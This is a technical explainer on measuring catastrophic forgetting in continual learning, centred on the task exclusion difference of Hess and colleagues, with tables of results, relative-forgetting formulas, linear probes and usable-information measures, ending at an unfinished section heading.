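# Detecting task-specific knowledge by comparing models trained with and without a task

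## Why comparing a model before and after training is not enough

Task exclusion is a method for finding out what a neural network learned only from one part of its training data. A researcher trains one network on all the data and a second in the same way without that part, then gives both the same test. If the first network does better, the difference in scores estimates what the missing part contributed. *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting* (Hess, Verwimp and colleagues, 2023) introduced this comparison under the name "task exclusion difference", and researchers also make it by removing single documents or whole subjects from a language model's training data. The method came out of a disagreement about forgetting. Researchers usually measure forgetting by testing one network twice, once just after it has learned something and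 again later, and this had led different groups to opposite conclusions.

### Learning one task after another

Most networks learn from all their data together, in shuffled order. In continual learning, the data arrive as a sequence of tasks, and the network trains on each in turn, usually without going back to earlier ones. Each task is a set of training data with its own test, and the sequence is called the task stream.

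The main experiments of Hess and colleagues use photographs of 100 kinds of thing, split at random into 20 tasks of five kinds each. The network trains on a stream of 19 tasks, one after another, and never on the twentieth. In one of the random orders, the sixth task is to tell apart two breeds of dog (Newfoundlands and Salukis), pencil boxes, trifles and garbage trucks. The network goes through the training images of these five kinds 50 times. It then trains on komondors, spider webs, lions, cocktail shakers and crates, and gets no further training on the previous five kinds.

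A network trained on one task after another usually does badly on the earlier tasks afterwards. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989 and Roger Ratcliff in 1990. Researchers commonly measure it as the network's score on a task right after training on it, minus its score on the same task after training on later tasks.

But a drop in the score can have two causes. All the layers of a network except the last turn an image into a list of numbers, called the representation, and the last layer computes the answer from those numbers. Training on new tasks may damage the representation, so that it no longer separates Salukis from Newfoundlands, or it may only rearrange the representation, so that the old last layer no longer works with it. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (Davari, Asadi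 and colleagues, 2022) gives an extreme example of rearrangement, in which the order of the numbers is shuffled. The representation is as useful as before, but the score collapses because the last layer applies its weights to the wrong numbers.

The standard tool for separating the two causes is the linear probe. The researcher freezes the representation, replaces the old last layer with a new one trained on the task's training images, and scores the result on the task's test images. A high score means that a simple linear rule can still solve the task from the representation, but this may not be because the model was trained on the task. The probe is itself trained on images of Salukis, and any reasonably good visual features will help it. *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*, a 2026 paper that itself relies on probes, accepts the warning that a successful probe does not straightforwardly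 show that task knowledge remains.

### Do representations forget?

Forgetting looked much milder with the probe. Davari and colleagues trained a network on a stream of ten tasks, each with ten image classes, and took no measures against forgetting. The network's accuracy on the first task fell from 82.2% to 20.8% by the end, but a linear probe on the final representation still reached 64.8%. In a shorter experiment with two tasks, accuracy at the output fell from about 85% to 63%, while the probe's accuracy fell by only 5.7 points. They concluded that in many commonly studied cases representations undergo "minimal forgetting, without losing critical task information".

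Zhang, Dou and Wu (2022), in *Feature Forgetting in Continual Representation Learning*, reached a similar conclusion with a different test. At each point in the stream of tasks, they trained the network further on samples from tasks it had never seen and measured its performance on them. The scores kept rising as the stream went on, although more slowly than those of a network trained on all the tasks together. They wrote that "there seems to be no 'catastrophic forgetting' in terms of representations", and that common methods for reducing forgetting raise scores on old tasks but do little for new ones.

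Kim and Han (2023), in *On the Stability-Plasticity Dilemma of Class-Incremental Learning*, reported "severe catastrophic forgetting" inside the network. They trained a network on 500 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and then on five further batches of 100 classes, keeping 20 stored examples of each old class. At every stage they froze the representation and trained a new last layer on all 1,000 classes. With plain continued training, the score fell from 60.4% to 52.2%, so the network had a worse representation after training on twice as many classes. The score for iCaRL, a well-known method against forgetting, fell similarly, from 61.8% to 53.9%. Five other methods changed the score by between −0.3 and +1.0 points. Kim and Han don't count this as success, because a network trained on all the classes together reached 70.8%, so these five had kept their old features largely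 by not learning new ones.

Part of the contradiction goes away once one sees that the three groups were not measuring the same thing. Davari and colleagues tested old tasks, Zhang and colleagues tested new ones, and Kim and Han's headline figure covers old and new classes together. Hess and colleagues give separate names to the two processes involved:

- *Feature forgetting* is the fall in the linear-probe score on a task in the stream, from just after training on it to some later point.
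- *Knowledge accumulation* is the rise in the linear-probe score on a task outside the stream, compared with a network whose weights are random.

A network's representation may get steadily better at images in general while it loses what was specific to trifles, so rising scores on new tasks are not evidence that the network has kept what it learned from old ones.

Feature forgetting also holds back knowledge accumulation. Zhang and colleagues considered forgetting at the output largely separate from representation quality, but they argued that losing features slows representation learning because the network has to relearn them when they next appear. To measure the effect of this loss, Hess and colleagues stored a copy of the network after every task and ran the probe on the joined representations of all the copies. This ensemble learns the same things as the ordinary network but keeps all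 of them. On the task outside the stream, its final probe score was 36.5 points above that of a random network, compared with 24.9 points for the ordinary network. This suggests that some of what the ordinary network forgot would have helped with tasks it had not yet been trained on.

Kim and Han's result is harder to explain. Hess and colleagues point to the large first block of training, which used half of the data before the stream of tasks began. In their own experiment, a network pre-trained on ImageNet quickly lost much of its generality when trained on a stream of five-class tasks. They suggest that no single small task could teach those broad features again. But Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, found negligible forgetting in the representations of their pre-trained networks, even with very few stored examples of old tasks. A large first block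 of training alone therefore does not explain the severe losses.

### Measuring the loss against the gain

The probe also makes forgetting look mild because it starts from a higher score. Before the network has trained on the sixth task, its output on that task is no better than guessing, which gives 20% with five classes. A linear probe does far better at that point because the five earlier tasks have already taught the network a good deal about images. Training on the sixth task can then add only a little to the probe score, so there is little to lose when the network later forgets the task.

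Hess and colleagues therefore divide the loss by the gain. Write $r_{i,j}$ for the score on task $j$ of the network as it stands just after training on task $i$. The relative forgetting of task $j$ after $n$ further tasks is

$$\frac{r_{j,j} - r_{j+n,j}}{r_{j,j} - r_{j-1,j}}$$

The top line is the ordinary before-and-after drop. The bottom line is how much the score rose while the network trained on the task. A value of 0 means that the whole gain is still there, and a value of 1 means that the score is back where it stood before the task. Here is an example with invented numbers, for the sixth task and a second test five tasks later:

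| | Before task 6 | Just after task 6 | Five tasks later | Gained | Lost | Relative forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 20% | 85% | 22% | 65 points | 63 points | 0.97 |
| Linear probe | 70% | 85% | 71% | 15 points | 14 points | 0.93 |

The representation had gained only 15 points from the task and lost 14 of them, while the output lost more than four times as many points.

Real measurements follow this pattern. Hess and colleagues found that for the sixth task, the output and the representation both lost nearly everything they had gained, and that for later tasks the representation lost at least as large a share as the output. So the 5.7-point loss that Davari and colleagues measured might be small or large, depending on what a probe would have scored before the first task. In *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) summarize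 the newer view that representations do forget, but that this is harder to detect and quantify.

The ratio becomes unreliable when a task adds very little, because the denominator is then close to zero and small random variations in training change the result a lot. Hess and colleagues found noticeably less stable curves for Barlow Twins, a training method that uses no labels and gains little from any single task.

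### Kept, or learned again?

The first few tasks in the stream were exceptions. Their relative forgetting rose to about 1 at the output, as it did for all the other tasks, but levelled off well below that in the representation. For the first task, it levelled off after only one or two new tasks. The network seems to have retained a good part of what it learned first.

A network could lose every feature it formed on the sixth task, which includes Newfoundlands, Salukis and a garbage truck, and then form useful features for dogs and large vehicles again on later tasks. Later tasks in the same sequence contain a miniature poodle, a Tibetan mastiff, a Walker hound, a malamute and a golden retriever, and one of them contains a school bus. This argument is even stronger for the first task, because the network is then learning for the first time things it could learn from any photograph, and eighteen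 more tasks follow.

There is good evidence that later training can raise the score on an old task. When Davari and colleagues trained with SupCon, a method that pulls images of the same class together in the representation, the probe score on the first task dropped and then rose again as training continued on later tasks, without any further images from the first. Retention alone cannot explain that rise. If later tasks can add to the score, a flat curve may reflect a loss and a gain that cancel out.

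Zhang and colleagues observed this in an artificial setting where they knew the right features in advance. Their tasks alternated between two sets of underlying features. The network's weights moved towards the first set during tasks that used it and drifted away during the tasks in between. Testing the network only after the first and third tasks would have missed the drift during the second.

A network may even represent forgotten data the same way as data it was never trained on. Lanzillotta and colleagues propose this as a hypothesis for networks that keep no old examples. They measured how far the average image of every other class extends along the directions in the representation that separate the classes currently in training. Shortly after a switch of task, the value for the old classes dropped to almost nothing and was indistinguishable from the value for classes still to come.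 The match is not complete, because some trace of the old classes can survive in other directions. Both of their measures of forgetting, one at the output and one in the representation, are before-and-after differences, so they don't compare the network with one that was never trained on the task.

Sometimes the design of an experiment rules out relearning. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small language models on sequences from an artificial grammar, then continued training on sequences that used only half of its rules. The models soon all but stopped producing the deleted rules. Their representations went on treating a deleted rule as equivalent to the surviving rules with the same meaning, and this broke down only after orders of magnitude more training. The grammar assigns its rules at random, so the surviving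 half offers next to no help in working out the deleted half. What persisted there had almost certainly been kept. (The verdict also depends on when one looks, since a test early in the second phase and one very late in it would give opposite answers.)

With photographs or ordinary text, nobody knows in advance how much training on one task helps with another, and the score before the task is a poor substitute for knowing this. In the invented example, the probe scored 70% before the sixth task and 85% after it. If it scores 79% at the end of the whole stream, relative forgetting is 6/15, or 0.4, and 9 of the 15 points seem to have survived. But a network that skipped the sixth task might also have improved on 70% by learning from the other tasks. If it had reached 78%, the sixth task would account for only one point of the final score, whereas if it had stayed at 70%, the task would account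 for all nine. The main network's scores are the same in both cases, so testing it more often would not distinguish them.

Comparing a model before and after training on a task doesn't show how well it would do on that task if its training had never included it. Knowledge that the other tasks can also supply is shared, and only the rest is specific to the task. Hess and colleagues measured the missing performance directly by training a network that skips the task.

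## The exclusion difference and what it found

Hess and colleagues write $f$ for the main model, which trains on every task in the stream, and $f^{-j}$ for the exclusion model, which skips task $j$. At any point in the stream, the exclusion difference is the main model's score on task $j$ minus the exclusion model's.

### How to calculate it

For the sixth task, the steps are:

1. Train the main model on all 19 tasks in order, and save a copy after each task.
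2. Train the exclusion model on the same tasks, in the same order and with the same settings, but leave out the sixth. Save copies at the same points.
3. Choose a point in the stream and take both models' copies from that point.
4. Run a linear probe for the sixth task on each copy.
5. Subtract the exclusion model's score from the main model's score.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for the other points in the stream.

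In symbols, the exclusion difference is

$$\mathrm{EXC}_{i,j} = \mathrm{LP}^{f}_{i,j} - \mathrm{LP}^{f^{-j}}_{i,j}$$

where $\mathrm{LP}^{f}_{i,j}$ is the main model's linear-probe accuracy on task $j$ just after training on task $i$. For instance, $\mathrm{EXC}_{19,6}$ is the difference on the sixth task at the end of the stream. While the main model trains on the sixth task, the exclusion model does nothing, so its score at that point is the one it had after the fifth.

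The main model's probe and the exclusion model's probe both train on images from the sixth task, but the exclusion model's representation was not trained on them. Both scores therefore include whatever the probe itself learns, and the difference between them comes from the representations, apart from random variation.

Before task $j$, both models have had the same training, so the difference should be about zero. It should jump when the main model trains on task $j$. The exclusion model still performs as the main model did before the task, so the height of this peak is roughly what the main model gained from the task. This gain is also the denominator of the relative forgetting ratio. After the peak, the difference can shrink because the main model forgets the task or because later tasks improve the exclusion model's score on it. If the difference reaches zero, the main model does no better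 on the task than if it had never trained on it.

### Results for the first nine tasks

The network in the main experiment was a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with 18 layers. It started from random weights and had no protection against forgetting. Hess and colleagues ran the experiment five times, each time with a different random division of the 100 classes into tasks. They give peak and final differences for the first nine tasks, so at least ten more tasks followed each of them. The last column below divides the final difference by the peak:

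| Task | Just after training on it | After all 19 tasks | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.234 ± 0.024 | 0.001 ± 0.004 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 0.159 ± 0.015 | 0.002 ± 0.011 | 1% |
| 3 | 0.151 ± 0.025 | 0.008 ± 0.004 | 5% |
| 4 | 0.165 ± 0.015 | 0.018 ± 0.013 | 11% |
| 5 | 0.119 ± 0.010 | 0.023 ± 0.012 | 19% |
| 6 | 0.132 ± 0.012 | 0.010 ± 0.010 | 8% |
| 7 | 0.140 ± 0.014 | 0.012 ± 0.015 | 9% |
| 8 | 0.130 ± 0.021 | 0.005 ± 0.007 | 4% |
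| 9 | 0.153 ± 0.008 | 0.012 ± 0.012 | 8% |

Each score is the fraction of a task's 500 test images classified correctly, and the figures after ± are standard errors over the five runs. Just after the first task, the main model classified about 117 more test images correctly than the exclusion model did. At the end of the stream, it classified only half an image more on average.

All nine curves stayed around zero before the task, peaked, and then quickly fell to almost zero. The advantage on the first task fell from 0.234 to 0.001, which is 0.4% of its original size. The fifth task kept the largest share, about 19% (from 0.119 to 0.023), but the standard error of its final value is half as large as the value. All nine final differences are slightly positive, but Hess and colleagues considered the errors too large to say whether a small real difference remains.

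The first version of the paper, from 2023, gives the actual scores for four tasks, together with two other networks for comparison. These are probe accuracies in percent at the end of the stream:

| Network | Task 1 | Task 6 | Task 11 | Task 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 74.6 | 77.7 | 76.7 | 78.4 |
| Exclusion model | 75.2 | 76.3 | 74.8 | 75.3 |
| Trained on one other task only | 72.7 | 74.8 | 73.0 | 71.4 |
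| Trained on all tasks together | 87.3 | 89.0 | 88.6 | 89.4 |

The exclusion differences here are −0.6, 1.4, 1.9 and 3.1 points. They grow as the number of tasks still to come falls from 18 to 3, which one would expect if specific knowledge fades gradually. This is only weak evidence, because the individual scores have standard errors of roughly one to three points.

In the bottom row, the network trained on all the tasks together scored 11 to 13 points higher than the main model. The main and exclusion models therefore did not agree just because the test was so easy that any decent network would reach the top score.

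Hess and colleagues included the third network to find out how much of the exclusion model's score comes from long training alone. They trained it from scratch on only the nineteenth task, for as many steps as the main model took across the whole stream. It scored only 1.5 to 3.9 points below the exclusion model. Much of the exclusion model's knowledge about Newfoundlands and trifles is therefore general knowledge of photographs, and training on five unrelated classes is enough to produce most of it. Training on many different tasks adds a few points.

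### Why the first tasks seemed to resist forgetting

The exclusion difference explains why the representation appeared to retain part of what it learned on the first few tasks. To see how, take the main model's score on task $j$ at some later point $i$, and subtract its score just before it trained on the task. Adding and subtracting the exclusion model's score splits the result in two:

$$\mathrm{LP}^{f}_{i,j} - \mathrm{LP}^{f}_{j-1,j} = \left(\mathrm{LP}^{f}_{i,j} - \mathrm{LP}^{f^{-j}}_{i,j}\right) + \left(\mathrm{LP}^{f^{-j}}_{i,j} - \mathrm{LP}^{f}_{j-1,j}\right)$$

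The first bracket is $\mathrm{EXC}_{i,j}$, the part specific to the task. The second compares the exclusion model's later score with the main model's score before the task. The two models had the same training before the task, so their scores at that point were about equal, and the second bracket is roughly what the exclusion model gained from the later tasks. We call this $S_{i,j}$, for shared.

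Relative forgetting is one minus the share of the original gain that is still there. The original gain is about $\mathrm{EXC}_{j,j}$, the height of the peak, and so

$$\text{relative forgetting} \approx 1 - \frac{\mathrm{EXC}_{i,j}}{\mathrm{EXC}_{j,j}} - \frac{S_{i,j}}{\mathrm{EXC}_{j,j}}$$

In the earlier invented example, 9 of the 15 points gained on the sixth task seemed to survive. If the exclusion model ended at 78%, 1/15 of the gain remains as task-specific knowledge, and 8/15 is knowledge that later tasks could supply.

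For the real first task, the specific share is 0.4%, so the network could also have learned practically everything it seemed to retain from the other 18 tasks. This is plausible because what it learns from the first task is so general. Hess and colleagues' scores for the task outside the stream imply that training on the first task alone raised the probe score there by about 19 points, compared with 23.4 points on the first task itself. The two figures concern different classes, so the comparison is rough, but most of what a network learns from its first few thousand photographs seems to help with any photograph. By the sixth task, the network already has these general features, and it learns something narrower from the new task. Later tasks do little to replace this narrower knowledge, and relative forgetting approaches 1.

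The formula also explains why the first tasks did not seem robust at the output. The exclusion model has no trained last layer for task $j$, so its output stays at chance however good its representation becomes. This makes the shared term zero, and relative forgetting follows the loss of specific knowledge. Relative forgetting can therefore differ greatly between the output and the representation even when both lose the same specific knowledge.

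The exclusion difference does not show whether the main model kept the shared features throughout or lost and relearned them, because its final score would be the same either way. Hess and colleagues mention relearning as a possibility, but in their conclusion they favour the view that the network retains shared knowledge because every task repeats it.

*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this view. It analyses a simplified network in which the features are known in advance and each is a direction in the representation. When a second task uses a feature in the same way as the first, training preserves it. The worst damage occurs when both tasks activate a feature but the second uses it for the opposite answer.

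In their model, training leaves a feature alone if the later task does not activate it. This makes the results on photographs puzzling, because knowledge specific to trifles might then be expected to survive later training on dogs and buses. Masip and colleagues identify several conditions under which it would not. A later task may activate the feature without using it, in which case training does not act to preserve it. Weight decay, a common setting that steadily shrinks a network's weights, can make unused features fade. They also expect greater damage in deeper networks, because a change in any earlier layer can disturb a feature in a later one. The network that Hess and colleagues trained had 18 layers and used weight decay, and its later photographs probably activated many of the features it had formed for earlier ones. Nobody has measured which of these conditions caused most of the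 damage in that network.

### A model that forgets nothing

The exclusion model shows how the main model would perform if it had never learned the task, and the ensemble of stored copies shows the main model's performance without any forgetting. On the task outside the stream, the ensemble's final gain over a random network was about one and a half times the main model's.

This comparison understates the effect of forgetting, because the ensemble and the main model are the same network until the second task begins. After the first task both scored about 64% on the outside task. Over the next 18 tasks, according to the scores in the first version of the paper, the main model gained 6.0 points and the ensemble gained 17.5, almost three times as much. (The gains of 9.3% and 27.4% in the revised version appear to be these same gains, as a share of the score after the first task.)

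The ensemble has an unfair advantage because joining 19 representations gives the probe 19 times as many numbers, and a linear rule separates classes more easily when it has more numbers. Hess and colleagues therefore compressed the joined representation to the length of a single one, keeping the directions in which it varied most. The compressed ensemble did slightly worse than the full one but still clearly better than the main model.

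A network trained on all the tasks together also avoids forgetting, and researchers often use it as the upper limit. But unlike the main model, it can also compare each class with all the others while it learns. Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*. They randomly split CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, into four parts with the same mix of classes, and trained networks on one part after another. The plain network reached a probe accuracy of 64.6%, the ensemble 70.4%, and a network that trained at every stage on all the images so far 74.3%. On a 100-class selection from ImageNet, the three scores were 78.3%, 80.6% and 82.8%. On both datasets, the ensemble, which forgets nothing, scored lower than the network that saw its data together.

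In a small experiment with handwritten digits, the first task was to tell odd from even digits in clean images, and the second was to tell small from large digits in noisy images. The test was to tell odd from even digits in noisy images. The ensemble had stored the representations from both tasks, but it did worse than a network trained on both together because it was missing knowledge that came from combining the tasks.

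The main model and the exclusion model both train on one task at a time, which limits what the exclusion difference can capture. If a network could learn something about Salukis only by seeing them alongside malamutes from another task, neither model learns it, so it does not appear in the difference. The difference measures what a task contributed in a particular stream, which may be less than it could have contributed under joint training.

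### Methods against forgetting

Hess and colleagues also measured the exclusion difference on the sixth task for four methods that are meant to reduce forgetting:

- Replay stores some old images, in this case 20 per class, and mixes them into the training on later tasks.
- MAS (Memory Aware Synapses) estimates which weights matter most for earlier tasks and penalizes changes to them.
- LwF (Learning without Forgetting) keeps a frozen copy of the network from before each new task, and trains the network to go on giving the copy's answers on the new images.
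- PackNet removes most of the network's weights after each task and reserves the remaining ones for that task, so that later training cannot change them.

Replay and MAS both had lower relative forgetting than plain training, but the exclusion difference did not show that either retained knowledge specific to the sixth task. LwF did retain some. PackNet forgets nothing because it never overwrites the weights it has reserved.

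The next table gives two other scores for each method, with plain training and the ensemble for comparison. The middle column shows the average probe accuracy on a task just after training on it, and the last column shows the final gain over a random network on the task outside the stream.

| Method | Just after each task | Gain on the outside task |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.860 | 0.249 |
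| Replay, 20 images per class | 0.815 | 0.247 |
| Replay, 50 images per class | 0.814 | 0.298 |
| Replay, 100 images per class | 0.821 | 0.309 |
| MAS | 0.792 | 0.259 |
| LwF | 0.852 | 0.321 |
| PackNet | 0.792 | 0.195 |
| Ensemble | 0.864 | 0.365 |

Replay and MAS seem to have reduced forgetting partly by learning less in the first place. Their scores just after each task were 4.5 and 6.8 points below those of plain training, and with 20 stored images per class neither gained much on the outside task. LwF learned new tasks almost as well as plain training, forgot less, and came closest to the ensemble. PackNet gained the least on the outside task. Hess and colleagues think this is because it gives each task its own set of weights, so the representations for different tasks have little in common.

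The final difference remained small even with larger replay memories. This result is more surprising because, with 100 stored images per class, the main model keeps training on a fifth of the sixth task's images until the end of the stream, while the exclusion model never trains on any of them. The gain on the outside task, meanwhile, rose from 0.247 to 0.309. Hess and colleagues explain that a larger memory lets the network learn more from the mixture of old and new images, but that the network still loses whatever it cannot learn from this mixture.

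Their later experiments fit this explanation. In the ImageNet test with four parts, Hess and colleagues found that storing about 3% of the old images gave a probe accuracy of 79.4%, below the ensemble's 80.6%. Storing about 15% matched the ensemble, and storing about 30% reached 81.3%. Because replay can beat an ensemble that forgets nothing, preventing forgetting cannot be its only benefit. They attribute the rest to seeing old and new images together. An exclusion model with replay also gets this benefit, because it stores images from all the other tasks. That may be why a larger memory improves both models while the difference between them stays small.

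The same replay result shows that relative forgetting and the exclusion difference can support different conclusions. A larger memory reduced relative forgetting in the representation, but the exclusion difference remained small. Under the decomposition, this suggests that the reduction came from the shared term. Relative forgetting alone would have suggested that the network was keeping more of each task.

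### Other training objectives and other images

The results so far come from networks trained to predict class labels. Hess and colleagues repeated the comparison on the sixth and eleventh tasks with SupCon and with the label-free Barlow Twins. For both methods, they describe the gain from any single task as marginal and the final difference as almost zero on average. Calling the gain marginal fits Barlow Twins better than SupCon, whose probe scores rose noticeably on each new task before falling again.

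Barlow Twins had little task-specific knowledge to lose, so a small final difference is weak evidence that it forgot. Its features are more similar across tasks, and the network encounters them repeatedly. Hess and colleagues suggest that this can make such a network appear to forget less. They do not call the forgetting catastrophic for either method, because neither makes its own class predictions to compare with the representation.

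Hess and colleagues also repeated their main experiments on CIFAR-100, divided into ten tasks of ten classes, with a slimmer version of the network. The general trends were the same, although some effects were smaller, which they attributed to the shorter stream. Replacing the linear probe with a rule that compares each test image with its 20 nearest training images lowered the scores but left the trends unchanged. All of these experiments used ordinary photographs, and every task in a stream came from the same collection. They leave open what would happen with tasks that have less in common. In the first version of the paper, they expected the network to accumulate less shared knowledge from such tasks and probably to forget more.

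### Use in later research

No later study appears to reuse or dispute the exclusion difference. The 2026 follow-up by Hess and colleagues uses the linear probe and the ensemble but not the exclusion model. Wasilewski and colleagues cite the original paper but measure forgetting in artificial data by how strongly the network represents each known feature. *Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning* (2025) describes representation forgetting as not yet well established, and treats Davari and colleagues' measure, the drop in probe accuracy, as the closest to its own.

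Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025) independently repeated part of the original experiment in *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* They tracked the probe score on the fifth task of a CIFAR-100 stream and saw it fall quickly to its level before training on that task. This confirms the before-and-after curve, but they did not train an exclusion model.

Kozal and colleagues considered leaving out single images to find those that a network classifies correctly only if it has trained on them. They judged this hard to do in a task stream, because removing images from one task changes what the network learns on all later tasks, and the number of possible combinations becomes enormous. Instead, they identified such images with networks trained on shuffled data. These images were a poor guide to what a network memorizes in a stream, since a probe on representations trained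 on other tasks could classify many of them correctly. The exclusion difference also depends on the stream. Skipping the sixth task changes the starting point for every later task, and the final difference includes all of these effects.

The nearest comparison in language models is in *Forget About It* (2025), which describes fine-tuning a model on a sequence of tasks that began with text simplification. After 2,000 steps, the model's error on text simplification was of the same order of magnitude as that of a second model trained only on the other tasks. The second model was trained on its tasks together rather than in sequence, so the two models differed in more than the missing task. The test also used the models' outputs rather than a probe, so it cannot show whether the first model's representations still held anything specific to text simplification.

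## How to measure what each model knows

After training both models, a researcher still has to choose a score that is fair to the model that never trained on the task. Hess and colleagues chose the linear probe. Other scores can lead to a different conclusion about the same two models, because some measure what a model already does and others measure what it could easily learn to do.

### Output accuracy

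Output accuracy is the share of test images for which a model's own last layer picks the right class. The exclusion model has no trained last layer for the task, so it always scores at chance.

Hess and colleagues point out that if nobody has told you what category x is, you can only guess which images belong to it, but if somebody shows you a few examples, you can pick out others. How well you do then depends on how well you can describe what you see. Measuring the exclusion model's output accuracy is like the first case, and using a probe is like the second. Two models can therefore both have output accuracy at chance even though one has a much better representation for the task.

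Comparing the models' outputs makes the task's contribution look too large at first. In the earlier invented example, the difference just after the sixth task would be 65 points at the output but only 15 with probes. The other 50 points come from having a trained last layer, which a little training could give to either model. Later in the stream, comparing outputs can make the contribution look too small, because the output difference drops to almost nothing once the main model's old last layer no longer fits its representation.

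The list of possible answers also affects the score. Hess and colleagues let the model choose only among the five classes of the task being tested. If it had to choose among all the classes seen so far, the test would become harder after every task, and the score might fall only because the list had grown.

Language models avoid the missing-layer problem because they use the same last layer to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in any text. A model trained without Korean therefore still gives every Korean token some probability. Its output score on Korean measures how well it predicts Korean now, but not how close it is to predicting Korean well.

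### Linear probes and nearest neighbours

A linear probe serves as the missing last layer. In their main experiments, Hess and colleagues trained it for 100 passes over the task's 2,500 training images. Both models' probes train on the same images, so subtracting one model's result from the other's cancels most of what the probes themselves learn.

The difference between the two models' probe scores is less informative when the test is easy. Suppose that with ten training images per class, the main model's probe scores 80% and the exclusion model's 65%. With 500 images per class, they might score 97% and 95%. The representations haven't changed, but the extra images make up for most of the exclusion model's disadvantage, and neither score has much room left to rise. A small difference near 100% is therefore weak evidence that the two models know the same things. In the experiments of Hess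 and colleagues, the network trained on all the tasks together scored higher than both models, which shows that neither was near the ceiling.

The probe can also miss knowledge that a linear rule can't extract. For each class, the probe multiplies each number in the representation by a weight and adds up the results, then picks the class with the highest total. For example, a representation might have two numbers that have the same sign for every Saluki and opposite signs for every Newfoundland. Together they identify the breed, but no weighted sum of them separates the two breeds. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the general case, in which a representation holds a lot of information about the label but a simple rule can use little of it.

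If later training turned the main model's knowledge into this form, the exclusion difference would be too small. Some evidence suggests that this effect isn't large in ordinary image classifiers. *Lost or Hidden?* (Filus, Corizzo and colleagues, 2026) tried to reconstruct a network's earlier representation from its later one, and found that a simple nonlinear conversion did not do significantly better than a linear one. A more powerful nonlinear method might still do better.

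Nearest-neighbour scoring predicts a test image's class from the training images closest to it in the representation. Researchers have to choose the number of neighbours, but they don't have to train a probe, so there is no training that could go wrong. Hess and colleagues found the same trends with this method as with a trained probe, so their results probably don't depend on how they trained the probe. The nearest-neighbour scores were lower, which they attributed to the method being a less effective way of using a representation.

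Nearest neighbours can handle the example with the two signs, because Salukis with the same pattern lie close together. But if a representation varies a lot with the background of a photograph and only slightly with the breed of dog, the closest images will be those with similar backgrounds. A linear probe can learn to ignore the background and put a large weight on the small difference between breeds, so it is less likely to miss knowledge that later training has weakened.

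### Loss in bits

Accuracy only measures whether the top answer was right. A probe also gives each class a probability, and its loss on an image is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the correct class. The loss is 1 bit when $p = 1/2$ and 2 bits when $p = 1/4$. Giving five classes equal probability results in a loss of 2.32 bits.

The loss can show a difference between probes even when their accuracy is nearly the same. If two probes classify nearly all images correctly, but one typically gives the right class a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.8, their losses are about 0.01 and 0.32 bits per image.

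Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, developed a theory of what such losses measure. They start from a predictive family $\mathcal{V}$, the set of prediction rules that somebody is allowed to use. For a linear probe, this is the set of all rules that compute a weighted sum for each class and turn the sums into probabilities. The $\mathcal{V}$-entropy of a label $Y$ given a representation $R$ is the lowest average loss that any rule in the family can achieve:

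$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R) = \inf_{g \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 g[R](Y)\right]$$

The usable information, or $\mathcal{V}$-information, is how much the representation lowers this loss compared with having no input at all:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R)$$

The family must include rules that ignore the input, so that usable information is never negative. If the family contains every possible rule, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information.

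Xu and colleagues use encrypted messages to explain the difference between the two kinds of information. In Shannon's theory, an enemy's encrypted messages contain as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text does, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. For anybody else, the encrypted text is almost useless, and decrypting it creates usable information.

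Shannon information would not help in comparing two networks, because any transformation that keeps different inputs distinct preserves all of it, as Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Conditional probing*. As long as the main model and the exclusion model both give different images different representations, they contain the same Shannon information about a dog's breed, and so does a network with random weights. The exclusion difference in Shannon bits would therefore be zero throughout the stream. The difference becomes informative only when the researcher limits the rules that can be used to read the breed from the representation.

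Write $R_i$ for the main model's representation after task $i$, and $R_i^{-j}$ for the exclusion model's. The exclusion difference in bits is then

$$\mathrm{EXC}^{\text{bits}}_{i,j} = I_{\mathcal{V}}(R_i \to Y) - I_{\mathcal{V}}(R_i^{-j} \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R_i^{-j}) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R_i)$$

The term $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ appears in both quantities and cancels. The researcher therefore trains a probe on each model and subtracts the main model's average test loss from the exclusion model's. If the main model's loss is 0.60 bits and the exclusion model's is 0.75, training on the task has added 0.15 bits of usable information per image. Hewitt and colleagues call this kind of subtraction "baselined probing", although their baseline was a simple representation of single words, not a second trained network.

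*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes the common scale as the main strength of usable information. Bits also allow the models to be compared on individual images. If the main model's probe gives the correct label for a Saluki image a probability of 0.8 and the exclusion model's probe gives it 0.4, the difference for that image is 1 bit. The difference can be negative for other images.

But a few images can dominate the average. Assigning a probability of 0.001 to the correct class adds about 10 bits to the total, as much as 100 images that add 0.1 bits each. Probes that fit their training images too closely tend to make such confident mistakes. Xu and colleagues warn that a complex family can also overfit, and that an overly simple one can miss the relationship altogether.

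They also prove a limit on the estimation error. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, an estimate from $N$ examples is off by no more than

$$4\,\mathfrak{R}_N + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

where $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how flexible the family is and $B$ is the largest loss that a single example can have. For 2,500 images, 90% confidence and no probability below 0.001, the second term alone is almost 1 bit. That is far too loose to confirm a difference of 0.15 bits. The limit covers the worst case and real errors are usually much smaller, but a researcher will learn more about them by repeating the experiment than from the formula.

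### When each model knows something different

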